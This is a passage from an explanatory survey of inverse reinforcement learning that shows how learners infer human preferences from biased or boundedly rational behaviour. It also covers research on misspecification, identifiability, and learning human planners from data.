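Alice and Beth know which restaurants are open. To model people who don't, Evans and colleagues represent beliefs as probabilities p(s) over the possible states of the world. The simulated person updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation and chooses actions by their average value across the states. A full description θ of the person has five parts: their beliefs, the value of each restaurant, the type of planner (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), the discount parameter k and the size of the random errors. The prior treats every value within a fixed range as equally likely.

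If Beth's longer route passes a closed noodle shop, her detour has another possible explanation. She may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. What the observer should infer about her taste for noodles depends on what she believed. If she was confident that the shop was open, the detour makes most sense if she likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, the detour is no evidence either way about her taste for noodles. The main reason to infer beliefs and tastes together is that a learner that estimated her beliefs first and her tastes afterwards would miss this connection.

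Evans and colleagues also gave the model three trips by one person, who went to a donut chain twice and to the vegetarian café once. A learner that ignores time inconsistency infers that this person prefers donuts and treats the café visit as a random error. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) that the person prefers the café. On the café trip the person took Beth's detour, which someone who prefers donuts would hardly take except by accident, whereas someone who prefers the café could easily have given in to temptation twice. The result depends on the prior for how error-prone people are, and the probability rises above 0.59 if that prior makes large random errors less likely.

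### Whether people draw the same conclusions

Evans and colleagues tested the model against human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's, after two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café best. They rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation for Alice's path and avoiding temptation as the most plausible for Beth's, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or liking long walks.

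In the second experiment, judges saw a single path with no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. Alice's path had 31 judges, and Beth's, which now passed the closed noodle shop, had 40. They most often mentioned false beliefs or simple preferences, such as not knowing about the nearer donut shop or liking the second one better, and mentioned temptation less often. The model's three leading explanations for each path matched the judges', and it also rated temptation lower. Temptation explains Alice's path only if the café's value falls within a narrow range, and Bayes' rule gives more weight to explanations that work for a wide range of values.

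The third experiment used the three trips. Of 50 judges, 54% thought that the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The model assigned this preference a probability of 59%, which is not directly comparable to a share of judges. Still, most judges did not conclude that the person preferred the donut shop, even though the person visited it twice and the café only once.

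Agreement with human judges shows that the model reasons roughly as people do about simple cases, but not that either is right, because the walkers were drawings with no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues say the two priorities for later work are finding a better standard than human judgement and using more realistic settings.

### What stays ambiguous when the bias is known

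Suppose a learner has unlimited data on a person's choices and knows that the person discounts hyperbolically and plans naively. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that the learner generally still cannot work out what the person would do without the bias.

They illustrate the bias with a gym example. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, while going home is worth 0. With k at 1, the sequence is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3, or 1, to someone who hasn't bought a membership yet. Once at the gym, the same person values exercising at −16 + 30/2, or −1, and would rather go home. A naive planner therefore buys the membership and doesn't use it, while a sophisticated planner never buys it. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the resolute planner, which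 sticks to its original preferences and exercises.

Now take a naive planner who values buying a membership at 1, exercising at −1 and the benefits at 0. This person also buys the membership and goes home. At each choice, the available actions have the same values as before (1 against 0 when buying, −1 against 0 at the gym), so the Boltzmann formula predicts the same behaviour for both people, including how often they err. Yet an assistant should encourage the first person to exercise, because without discounting exercise brings them a total of 13, and should leave the second person alone, because they just like having a membership.

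The theorem applies to nearly all environments in which every episode eventually ends, and to all three types of planner. But it concerns data from one environment, and changing the options can help. If a membership bound the buyer to exercise, the first person would value it exactly as much as an ordinary one, because a naive planner expects to exercise anyway. The second person would prefer the ordinary membership. Evans and colleagues get some of this benefit by combining trips through different arrangements of restaurants, and rely on their prior for the rest.

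### Wrong beliefs about how actions work

The noodle shop example involved a false belief about the state of the world, but people can also be wrong about what their own actions do. Someone braking on ice may press the pedal in a way that would work well on a dry road. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that such a person acts almost optimally given their own understanding of how the world responds, and try to infer that understanding from the person's actions.

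They do this in two stages. The learner first watches the person perform tasks with known goals, and searches for the rules of motion under which those actions would have been sensible. In the terms of the Boltzmann formula, the value of each action is

Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where V(s′) is the value of the next situation and γ is the discount on the future. Other methods calculate the average E over what really happens next. Reddy and colleagues calculate it over what the person expects to happen next, and adjust those expectations until the formula fits the observed actions. In the second stage, the learner keeps the recovered expectations fixed and uses them to infer the person's goals in new tasks.

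The first stage needs more than one task, with different targets. If the person always heads for the same target, their actions fit the belief that every button leads straight there. Different targets rule this out, because the same belief about a button has to explain the person's actions in every task. Reddy and colleagues tested this on a seven-by-seven grid with a simulated user whose direction buttons were scrambled. The learner's estimate of what the user thought each button did became more accurate as the number of targets rose. In another simulation, the user steered a moving object as though it had no inertia, and the learner recovered exactly that mistake.

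They also tried the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The learner found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. It then inferred where each player expected the craft to go next and fired whichever thruster would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

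Reddy and colleagues take this as evidence that the recovered beliefs were accurate. But the assistance also slowed the craft by 30% on average, which would help a player who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reactions. The experiment doesn't separate false beliefs from slow reactions, and either can cause the same crashes.

The result also relies on knowing the goals in the first stage. In a grid simulation, Reddy and colleagues tried estimating the rewards and the beliefs about motion together, without tasks whose goals were known. This did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, and they connect this to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

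### People who stop planning too soon

The limitations so far leave the person's reasoning intact. Alice uses odd discounts and the Lunar Lander player uses the wrong physics, but both calculate perfectly. Real people also run out of time or patience to think. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who plans a few steps, acts, and plans again.

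Their simulated agent first draws a random search budget, which is the number of situations it will consider before it stops searching. It favours routes that seem to lead towards the goal, then follows the best partial plan it has found. When the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and searches again. In a maze with locked doors, this agent may use its only key on the first door between it and a blue gem, then find a second locked door behind the first. It can no longer reach the gem, but an observer can still tell that the gem was its goal.

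To infer the goal, the learner keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every observed move, it gives more weight to guesses that predicted the move and drops unlikely ones. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches its end, which saves a lot of computation. Tan and colleagues call this method Sequential Inverse Plan Search.

In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal at intervals along ten routes, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. The method's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The Boltzmann learner did badly when an agent walked back for a forgotten key, because it treats undoing a step as a fairly likely random error and so learns little from it.

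The next table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a route. The Boltzmann learner had to work out the best action for every goal in advance, and in the larger tasks this calculation usually didn't finish. Tan and colleagues therefore added a version that received the observed routes beforehand, so that it could focus on the relevant situations.

| Task | Possible goals | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Boltzmann learner | Boltzmann learner given the routes |
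|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Detecting a computer intrusion | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The Boltzmann learner that received the routes did best in three of the four tasks, so the new method's advantage in accuracy comes mostly from needing less computation. In the maze, the new method took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for the ordinary Boltzmann learner. Its better model of planning matters more for interpreting failures as people do than for accuracy.

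Most of these routes came from simulated agents, and the inefficient ones came from the same kind of planner that the method assumes. On routes from five human volunteers, the method identified the goal 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time with the blocks. Its accuracy with the blocks fell to 43% when the simulated agent judged progress by a cruder rule than the method assumed.

### How much thinking a person did

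A fixed guess about how far ahead people plan will be wrong for many of them, since a chess master looks further ahead than a beginner. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the amount of thinking as an unknown to infer. For example, someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one might take the orange star whenever it is easy to find, but settle for the blue one when the route to the orange star is hard to work out. If the easy and hard routes are equally long, the Boltzmann formula can't explain this difference, because it depends only on how good an option is, not on how hard it is to find. A limit on thinking explains it, and a learner that knows the limit can help by giving a hint at the first turn.

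Testing every possible amount of thinking would normally mean rerunning the planner for each one. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using planners that improve their answer step by step and can stop at any time. A 20-step run also produces the answer for every smaller number of steps, so the learner gets all 20 answers with about as much computation as the longest run alone.

In simulated mazes, they created five agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead. Their model recovered these limits almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, against 20% for a Boltzmann model. Conditions were ideal because the agents followed the same rules as the model. With real people, the gain almost disappeared. In chess, the model predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.77% for an existing method that also simulates search but adjusts a different setting. In a game where one player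 describes a colour and another picks it out, the two approaches were about equal.

The inferred limits were more informative than the predictions. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move, as one would expect if they measure thinking. But Jacob and colleagues didn't infer goals and limits together in chess. They assumed that every player wanted to win, and they learned how good each position was before estimating how much each group of players thought.

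### What a person attends to

People also simplify a problem by ignoring parts of it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who attends to a few objects on the road and plans as though the others were not there. The value of a selection is how well the resulting plan actually turns out, minus one point for each object the driver has to keep in mind. A bias then adds or subtracts points for particular kinds of object. For example, someone used to driving in southern California might be biased against noticing ice.

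In their example, a car gains 100 points for reaching its goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. On ice, it slips sideways with probability 0.4. A driver with no limits avoids both ice patches. One with a moderate bias drives over the first patch but avoids the second, and one with a strong bias drives over both and risks hitting the parked cars. As with the overconfident agent described earlier, a learner unaware of the bias could conclude that the last driver doesn't much mind a collision.

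Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover each bias from 125 drives. They recovered biases with small consequences, such as ignoring traffic cones, better than biases with large ones, such as ignoring parked cars. When ignoring an object would have serious consequences, the driver attends to it despite the bias, so the bias hardly affects the driving. They also applied the method to simulated drivers in street scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. In all these tests, the learner already knew the drivers' goals.

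### A teacher who is still learning

All of these methods assume that the person's limitations stay the same while the observer watches. But someone who has just moved to a new city doesn't yet know which restaurants they like, so their early choices are partly experiments. The two results mentioned earlier from *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* are about this kind of person, and their proofs show why the results depend so much on what the observer assumes about how the person improves.

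The weaker assumption is that the person's average regret, measured against the best dish on the menu, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the person by guessing that the person's favourite is the last dish they ordered. If the values lie between 0 and 1, the observer loses at most one point more in total than the person lost by experimenting. When there are many situations, the observer guesses separately for each and can lose up to one extra point per situation.

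The observer can't learn much else. Suppose the person orders dumplings every night from the start. They have no regret whether dumplings are the only good dish or every dish is equally good. Even after a thousand more dinners, the observer can't tell which is true, and in at least one of the two cases the observer's total error keeps growing in proportion to the number of meals. If the restaurant runs out of dumplings, the observer won't know what to suggest instead.

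The stronger assumption is that the person's estimates of the dishes' values approach the true values, and that the person always chooses by the Boltzmann formula. This person keeps making mistakes, and the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is. Suppose they order dumplings 60% of the time, noodles 30% and soup 10%. The difference in value between two dishes is the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, divided by β. With β at 1, dumplings are worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more than noodles, and noodles are worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more than soup.

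The observer can count all the orders, including early ones made when the person's estimates were wrong. The proof assumes that the total error in those estimates grows more slowly than the number of meals, so the early orders matter less and less. If the total error grows as the square root of the number of meals, the observer's average error shrinks roughly as one over that square root.

For the guarantee to hold, the observer has to know β, and every dish has to appear at least once in the record. The observer can recover only the differences in value between dishes, and the guarantee is weak for dishes the person rarely orders. With many situations, accuracy also depends on how often the person enters each one.

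The stronger result therefore depends on an assumption about mistakes that is hard to believe fully. As the paper points out, a person would have to know the precise value of every option to err in exactly the right proportions. If someone orders soup one night in ten because their partner likes it, their choices don't fit the formula, and the observer's conclusion about soup would be wrong.

### What the method costs

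Each method in this family requires someone to specify the possible limitations in advance. The model of Evans and colleagues can infer that Alice is naive because they included naive planners in it, but it could not infer that she went into the donut shop to get out of the rain. A learner whose list omits the real cause will choose the best explanation on the list, and may be confident in it even though it is wrong. Some researchers therefore try to learn the planner from data with a neural network. Goals present the same problem, since the features used to describe a reward inevitably leave out some of what the expert cared about, as Rawat and Rust note.

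Adding a bias takes only a few more lines of code, because Evans and colleagues wrote their agents in a programming language that does the Bayesian inference automatically. But they divided each continuous quantity into a grid of values and considered every combination, so the computation needed to run the program grows quickly. Three restaurants with an immediate and a delayed value each, two uncertain beliefs, a discount parameter and an error parameter make ten quantities. With ten values for each, there would be ten billion possible people for each type of planner, and the learner would have to work out how every one of them would act. Another limitation with ten possible strengths would multiply that number by ten.

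The number of possibilities can also grow quickly in other models. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a learner that starts with one guess for every combination of a goal and a possible state of the world, even though it assumes that the person has no false beliefs. In the driving model of Banerjee and colleagues, a driver may attend to any subset of the objects on the road, so ten objects give 1,024 subsets and twenty give more than a million. In their continuous tasks, Reddy and colleagues described the player's beliefs about motion with at most seven numbers, and they expect that using more numbers would require better ways of ruling out false solutions.

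Approximation makes larger problems manageable. Tan and colleagues could not calculate the exact posterior, because that requires summing over every plan the agent might have had at every step, so they approximated it with ten guesses for each goal. This worked well in their tests, but they still had to give the learner a complete list of goals, and the longest list had only 20.

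## How much harm does a wrong model of the mistakes do?

Any list of possible limitations will leave some out, so a learner's assumptions about how its teacher chooses are always partly wrong, which researchers call misspecification. Even slightly wrong assumptions can lead to a badly wrong reward function. For example, a learner that treats a systematic bias as random noise can conclude that a person wants something that harms them, as it did with the daily smoker who wished to quit.

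Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker pleasure worth 4 now and causes harm worth 6 later, while declining it is worth 0. The cigarette's true value is 4 − 6, or −2. But the smoker gives later harm only half its weight, so the cigarette seems to be worth 4 − 3, or +1. With β at 1, the smoker accepts about 73% of the cigarettes offered. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers from that rate that a cigarette is worth +1 to the smoker.

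More data makes the learner more certain of this, because the random slips average out but the discounting doesn't. Its 95% interval for the value would run from roughly 0.6 to 1.4 after 100 offers, and from 0.96 to 1.04 after 10,000.

A machine that maximises the inferred reward does more harm than one that copies the smoker. The copying machine would accept 73% of the cigarettes, for an average loss of about 1.5 per offer. The maximising machine would make sure the smoker took every one, for a loss of 2 per offer. Deciding by coin toss would lose only 1 on average, so here the machine would do better to ignore the smoker's behaviour.

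### Accurate predictions and wrong values

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans argue, much as Christiano did, that training a model to predict behaviour doesn't correct such errors. Their examples show how a learner can predict well while being wrong about what the person knew, could do or was planning.

If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes people know the opening hours will infer that this person wanted a walk, not a coffee. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a learner that assumes people remember them will infer that this person likes resetting them. A person who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

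A learner can also be wrong about the actions themselves. If it thinks a person could have done something that was impossible for them, it may infer that they strongly wished to avoid it. A video might show a pilot hitting back by reflex when attacked, and philosophers and neuroscientists could argue about whether the blow reveals anything about his values. Software that labels actions in video frames builds in an answer, and the learner can't revise it from the footage because the footage doesn't show the mental process behind the blow.

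Steinhardt and Evans worked through one case numerically. A person has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers the person's utility by 1, and finishing brings a reward that the learner has to infer, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. A perfect planner would do the work on the first day or never, but this person waits until the last possible day. One learner models the person as a good planner who makes random errors of unknown size. After six days of waiting, it is very confident that the reward is less than 1, meaning that the person doesn't care about the paper. It is most wrong at this stage, when a reminder would be most useful. When the person finally does the work, this learner attributes most of the record to random error, and its estimate returns to about where it started. A second learner, which allows for hyperbolic discounting,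 never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

Long plans cause trouble for a different reason. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but small errors elsewhere could bring its accuracy below 99%. A learner that chose the more accurate model would then infer the wrong goal. The error would become apparent if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the learner would expect the person to continue the boring work when the person would take the shortcut.

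The available data makes this more likely. Internet companies mostly have short records of many people, or long records of what one person does online. Such a record might show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or internship that followed. Rohin Shah, who republished the essay in a series on value learning, noted that this particular worry would disappear if the learner had the person's whole policy.

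A correct account of the underlying structure may improve only a few rare predictions. The right model might still predict finer details better, since someone studying for an exam behaves differently from someone reading for fun. Steinhardt and Evans consider this objection reasonable but point to the history of language modelling. Linguistic theory suggested that models built on grammatical trees would predict text better than models that treat it as a string of words, but they did not.

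More data would not solve Steinhardt and Evans's last example. Bob, a long-term smoker, would go on smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may expect to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking would correctly predict his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including many that never arise. Steinhardt and Evans still think an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. People would agree because of what they know about addiction, but that knowledge is hard to write down as a rule about which predictions a model should get right. A learner could resolve the café case by finding out what the walker believed, but Bob's case is a practical instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

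### Eight kinds of imperfect planner

These examples show that a wrong model can mislead a learner, but not how often or how badly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the damage for a whole family of limitations. They started from the Bellman equation, the standard description of perfect planning:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the value of situation s. For each action a, the planner takes every situation s′ that might come next, adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of s′, and averages the results, weighted by the probabilities P. V(s) is the highest of these averages. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, a computer starts with a guess for V and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

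Chan and colleagues produced each limitation by changing one part of this equation, with a number that sets its strength.

| Part of the equation | Limitation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Random error | An average that favours better actions replaces the maximum, as in Boltzmann rationality |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | The person treats the likeliest outcome as more certain than it is |
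| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem more likely than they are, or less |
| Reward | Loss aversion | Large gains and losses count for less than their full size, and losses weigh more than gains |
| Adding present and future | Caring about peaks | The person aims for the best single moment instead of the largest total |
| Discount | Impatience | The person uses a smaller γ |
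| Discount | Short horizon | The person counts only the next few steps |
| Discount | Hyperbolic discounting | A hyperbolic formula replaces the fixed γ |

They tested these planners in 20 randomly generated decision problems. Each problem had ten situations and two actions, and each action led to one of two situations. Three of the situations carried rewards with four possible values each, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched up to 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each candidate.

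Their measure was log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward function. A learner that is certain of the right answer scores 0. If all 64 candidates start out equally likely, a learner that ignores the behaviour scores ln 64, or about 4.2. A learner that becomes confident in a wrong answer can score much worse. If it gives the true reward function a probability of one in ten thousand, it scores about 9.2.

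### Treating a biased person as merely noisy

Chan and colleagues then had a learner assume that everyone was a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10, whatever their actual limitation. This wrong assumption did far more damage than any difference between the limitations. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial probabilities.

One example of the error uses a five-by-five grid of slippery ice, where a walker tries to reach one of two rewards without falling into a hole. When a walker who looks at most four steps ahead goes to the nearer reward, the Boltzmann learner concludes that the farther one can't be worth much more.

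A learner doesn't need an exact model of the limitation, though. It often did much better than the Boltzmann learner when it assumed the right kind of limitation but the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, treating a walker with a short horizon as an impatient one or the reverse.

In the smoking example, suppose a learner knows that the pleasure of a cigarette is worth 4 and that smokers play down later harm, but it thinks they count the harm at 60% instead of half. Their choices still imply a perceived harm of 3, so the learner infers a real harm of 3/0.6, or 5, and a value of −1 for the cigarette. The size of that value is wrong, but it is correctly negative, and it stays negative as long as the learner assumes a figure below 75%. The Boltzmann learner in effect assumes 100%, so it infers a value of +1.

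### What a known bias can reveal

More surprisingly, a learner with the correct model could sometimes identify the reward better by watching a limited teacher than by watching a perfect planner. With 30 steps to watch, this happened for at least one strength of every limitation except loss aversion. Chan and colleagues had expected a perfect planner to be the easiest to learn from. Moderate optimism helped most, but many other strengths of the limitations made inference harder, especially extreme ones.

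A learner can learn about a reward from behaviour only if different rewards would lead to different behaviour, but perfect planners with different tastes often do the same thing. A Boltzmann chooser's slips, like the occasional orders of noodles and soup, also show how much worse the other options are. Chan and colleagues use this to prove that, in some problems, a learner can completely identify the true reward from Boltzmann behaviour but can learn nothing about which candidate reward is true from perfect behaviour.

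Short-sightedness can have the same effect. In one version of the icy grid, a large reward is worth 4 and a small one is worth either 1 or 0. The perfect planner detours around the hole to the large reward in both cases. A walker who looks five steps ahead goes for the small reward when it is worth 1, so an observer can tell from the walker's path whether the small reward is worth 1 or 0.

The driving task is closer to real life. A simulated driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane, which contains two slower cars, and also wants to keep up speed. The four possible drivers differ only in how much they care about speed. When they plan seven steps ahead, all four merge between the other cars. When they plan only three or five steps ahead, the drivers who care most about speed go off the road to overtake the car in front, and the others merge. Going off the road is a bad manoeuvre, but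 it shows an observer that the driver cares a lot about speed, which the observer couldn't learn by watching the drivers who plan seven steps ahead.

The next table gives the results when the learner knew the horizon. A learner that ignored the driving would have a log loss of ln 4, or about 1.386. The last two columns come from a second method, which returns a single best estimate of the reward. Similarity is 1 for a perfect estimate. The driving score is 1 for the best possible drive and 0 for going straight ahead at constant speed.

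| Driver's horizon | Log loss | Similarity to the true reward | Driving score with the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The learner found out almost nothing about the reward from the most far-sighted driver. Its poor estimate still led to fairly good driving, probably because the same manoeuvre suited most of the possible rewards. A wrong reward function does more damage when a machine uses it for a new task. Chan and colleagues also started the second method's search from the true reward, an advantage it would lack in practice.

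All of these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that they could not assign a bias to a real person, since people have a mixture of biases, some of them still undiscovered. They also could not have checked the learner's conclusions about what real participants wanted, because they would have had to infer this themselves from behaviour or from what the participants told them, and a wrong assumption would have gone unnoticed. Each simulated person had one limitation of constant strength, and in the small problems the learner could calculate every probability exactly. The experiments therefore show how much a good model of human error could help, but not whether anyone can build one. Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, which would work only if the learner knew that the people were acting this way.

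### Which errors the standard models tolerate

An experiment can test only the biases its designers thought to include. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask more generally which wrong assumptions still guarantee a good answer.

Let f be the planner the learner assumes, and g the teacher's real planner. If the true reward function is R\*, the learner sees the policy g(R\*). It then infers some reward function R′ that would produce the same policy if its assumption were true, so that f(R′) = g(R\*). The model f tolerates the error if R′ is close enough to R\*, whatever R\* is. Skalse and Abate also require that the teacher never does anything the learner considers impossible, and that the learner would get a good enough answer if its assumption were true.

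Two reward functions can count as "close enough" by either of two standards. The weaker standard requires them to have the same best policies, while the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The stronger standard matters because a machine often can't find the best policy and has to choose between imperfect ones.

Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wide range of errors. The teacher can follow any rule that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the most frequent. For example, someone might usually order the best dish on the menu but pick a dish at random one night in ten. The Boltzmann formula is wrong about this person because they are as likely to pick a terrible dish as a mediocre one. The learner will still identify the favourite, but it will also conclude that all the other dishes are equally good, so it fails the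 stronger standard.

The theorem's guarantee holds only if the teacher's most frequent action is the best one. The smoker doesn't meet this condition, because they accept 73% of cigarettes when declining would be better.

Under the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong value of β and nothing else. If the learner assumes that β is 1 and it is really 2, every inferred difference in value will be twice as large as it should be, which leaves the ranking unchanged. (This applies to a single teacher. When a learner combines ratings from several people, it may have to adjust β for each of them.)

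Most other methods use one of two alternatives. The optimality model assumes the teacher never makes a mistake, and it tolerates no error in that assumption. The maximal causal entropy model assumes people maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their behaviour varied. Under the stronger standard, it tolerates an error in the size of the bonus but no other error.

The Boltzmann model can tolerate some error because it lets the learner infer more from behaviour than it needs. The exact frequencies of different actions indicate the scale of the rewards as well as their order, so an error that distorts only the scale does no harm. The optimality model uses only the information about which actions are best, all of which the learner needs, so it lacks this tolerance.

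### Small errors about time and chance

None of the three models is robust to any error, however small, in the discount rate or in the probabilities of each action's outcomes. The same is true of almost any model in which a person chooses actions by their expected total reward. This is because of an ambiguity that exists even when the learner's assumptions are correct.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner with a correct Boltzmann model and unlimited data can rank all policies correctly in the environment where it watched the teacher. If the teacher never errs, the learner can generally identify only the best policies. In both cases, the learner has no guarantee about an environment where actions lead to even slightly different results.

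For example, suppose a person's choices show that a bet on a fair coin is worth 1 to them on average. That fits a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails, but also −998 for heads and 1,000 for tails. As long as the coin is fair, the difference doesn't matter. If heads starts to come up 51% of the time, the bet is worth 1.02 under the first reward function and about −19 under the second. A learner that is wrong about the coin from the start has a similar problem.

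A wrong discount rate creates the same gap. Suppose a person discounts the future by 10% per step and often takes an action that brings an immediate reward of 1. A learner that assumes a rate of 9% can explain this behavior equally well by inferring that the action brings a reward of −909 now and 1,000 one step later, since it would also value that at 1 (−909 + 0.91 × 1,000). At the person's real discount rate, those rewards would be worth −9 (−909 + 0.9 × 1,000). A machine that learned this reward function and later corrected its discount rate would therefore start to avoid the action.

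Keeping the wrong rate would do no harm if the machine stayed in the same environment. The machine would take whichever action the person takes most often, which for a Boltzmann chooser is the best one. But it would only be copying the person without the random slips, and nothing guarantees that it would choose well in new situations.

The 2023 results count any difference in the ranking of policies as a failure, however small. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the size of the error. Hong and colleagues had earlier used the plain distance between two lists of rewards, which can mislead. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are close but represent opposite preferences, while rewards of 1 and 1,000 are far apart but may lead to the same choices. The new measure removes the parts of each reward function that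 never affect the ranking, scales the rest to a standard length, and compares the results. It runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones.

However small the error in the assumed discount rate, the learner can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large. The same holds for errors about what actions lead to.

Small errors in the observed policy do even more harm by this measure, and every finite record contains some. If a model's predicted behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, as in the Boltzmann model, we can't guarantee that the inferred reward will be any closer to the true one than the maximum distance of 1. For example, someone with β = 1 who values coffee 0.001 more than tea will choose coffee 50.025% of the time. An observer would need to see millions of choices to tell them apart from someone who slightly prefers tea.

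### How much weight a worst case deserves

That last example is less alarming than the theorem. Someone who barely prefers coffee loses almost nothing if they get tea, but the measure rescales all preferences to the same length, so it counts this as a complete reversal. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof shows a problem only for reward functions very close to zero, which they consider unlikely. The error would matter more for a person who makes so many random mistakes that even strong preferences hardly show in their choices.

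The theorems about time and chance are also about worst cases. A single pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee, even if the learner would do well with nearly all others. Few people would seriously consider the hypothesis that a bettor loses 998 on heads and gains 1,000 on tails. In the experiments of Chan and colleagues, the learner's 64 candidates did not include such a hypothesis, because they all had a simple form and a narrow range of values. This helps explain how a learner with the wrong discount rate could still do well there, even though the theorems don't guarantee it.

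Restricting the candidate reward functions can restore a guarantee. Skalse and Abate give the example of a case where the person is known to value exactly one step, such as crossing a finish line. The discount rate then doesn't affect which policy is best, so an error in it is harmless. But the restriction helps only if the true reward function is among the remaining candidates, and someone who excludes strange rewards makes a normative assumption about what people can want.

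In the smoker example, pleasure worth 4 and harm worth 6 would pass any reasonable restriction on the values, but the learner still gets the sign wrong because its model leaves out the bias. Errors about which options a person had can also mislead the learner when the values are ordinary. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that these errors can be catastrophic. Skalse and Abate recommend that engineers check learned reward functions carefully, combine behaviour with other kinds of data, and use methods designed to withstand errors, such as one that Viano and colleagues proposed in 2021 for wrong beliefs about what actions lead to.

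In a 2025 summary of the first paper, also called *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse describes the method as surprisingly robust to some errors and sensitive to others. The Boltzmann model seems to give reasonable answers in a fairly broad range of situations, but nearly every plausible model is sensitive to errors in the discount rate or the effects of actions. Skalse expects this to hold, at least approximately, even for models of human choice learned from data.

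## Can the pattern of mistakes be learned from data instead of assumed?

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tested whether it was feasible to do without one. They represented the planner as a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, and fitted it to a teacher's behaviour without specifying which biases to look for. They accepted that anyone who did know all the biases would do better to use that knowledge.

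Like Reddy and colleagues, they used two steps. In the first, the learner knows what the teacher wanted. It gives the network a map of the environment and the reward function, then adjusts the network until its output matches what the teacher did. In the second, the learner sees behaviour but doesn't know the reward, so it keeps the network fixed and adjusts a guess at the reward until the network's output matches the behaviour.

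Suppose the learner has records of earlier papers by the student who misses deadlines, and knows that the student wanted to submit each one on time. A network fitted to those records would learn to plan as the student does, allowing two weeks for four weeks' work. When the student starts a new project of unknown importance, the learner looks for the reward function that would lead this overoptimistic planner to produce the observed dates.

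Shah and colleagues used a network whose layers repeat the calculation in the Bellman equation ten times. The numbers it learns include the chances that a move will succeed, so it can represent a teacher who misjudges those chances.

### Avoiding the impossibility theorem

If the planner could be any function, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would apply and the fitted reward could be anything. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the teacher plans in the same way in similar environments. They call this a strong assumption, because people may have rules of thumb for particular tasks. For example, someone who always underestimates how long writing takes may still leave on time for trains.

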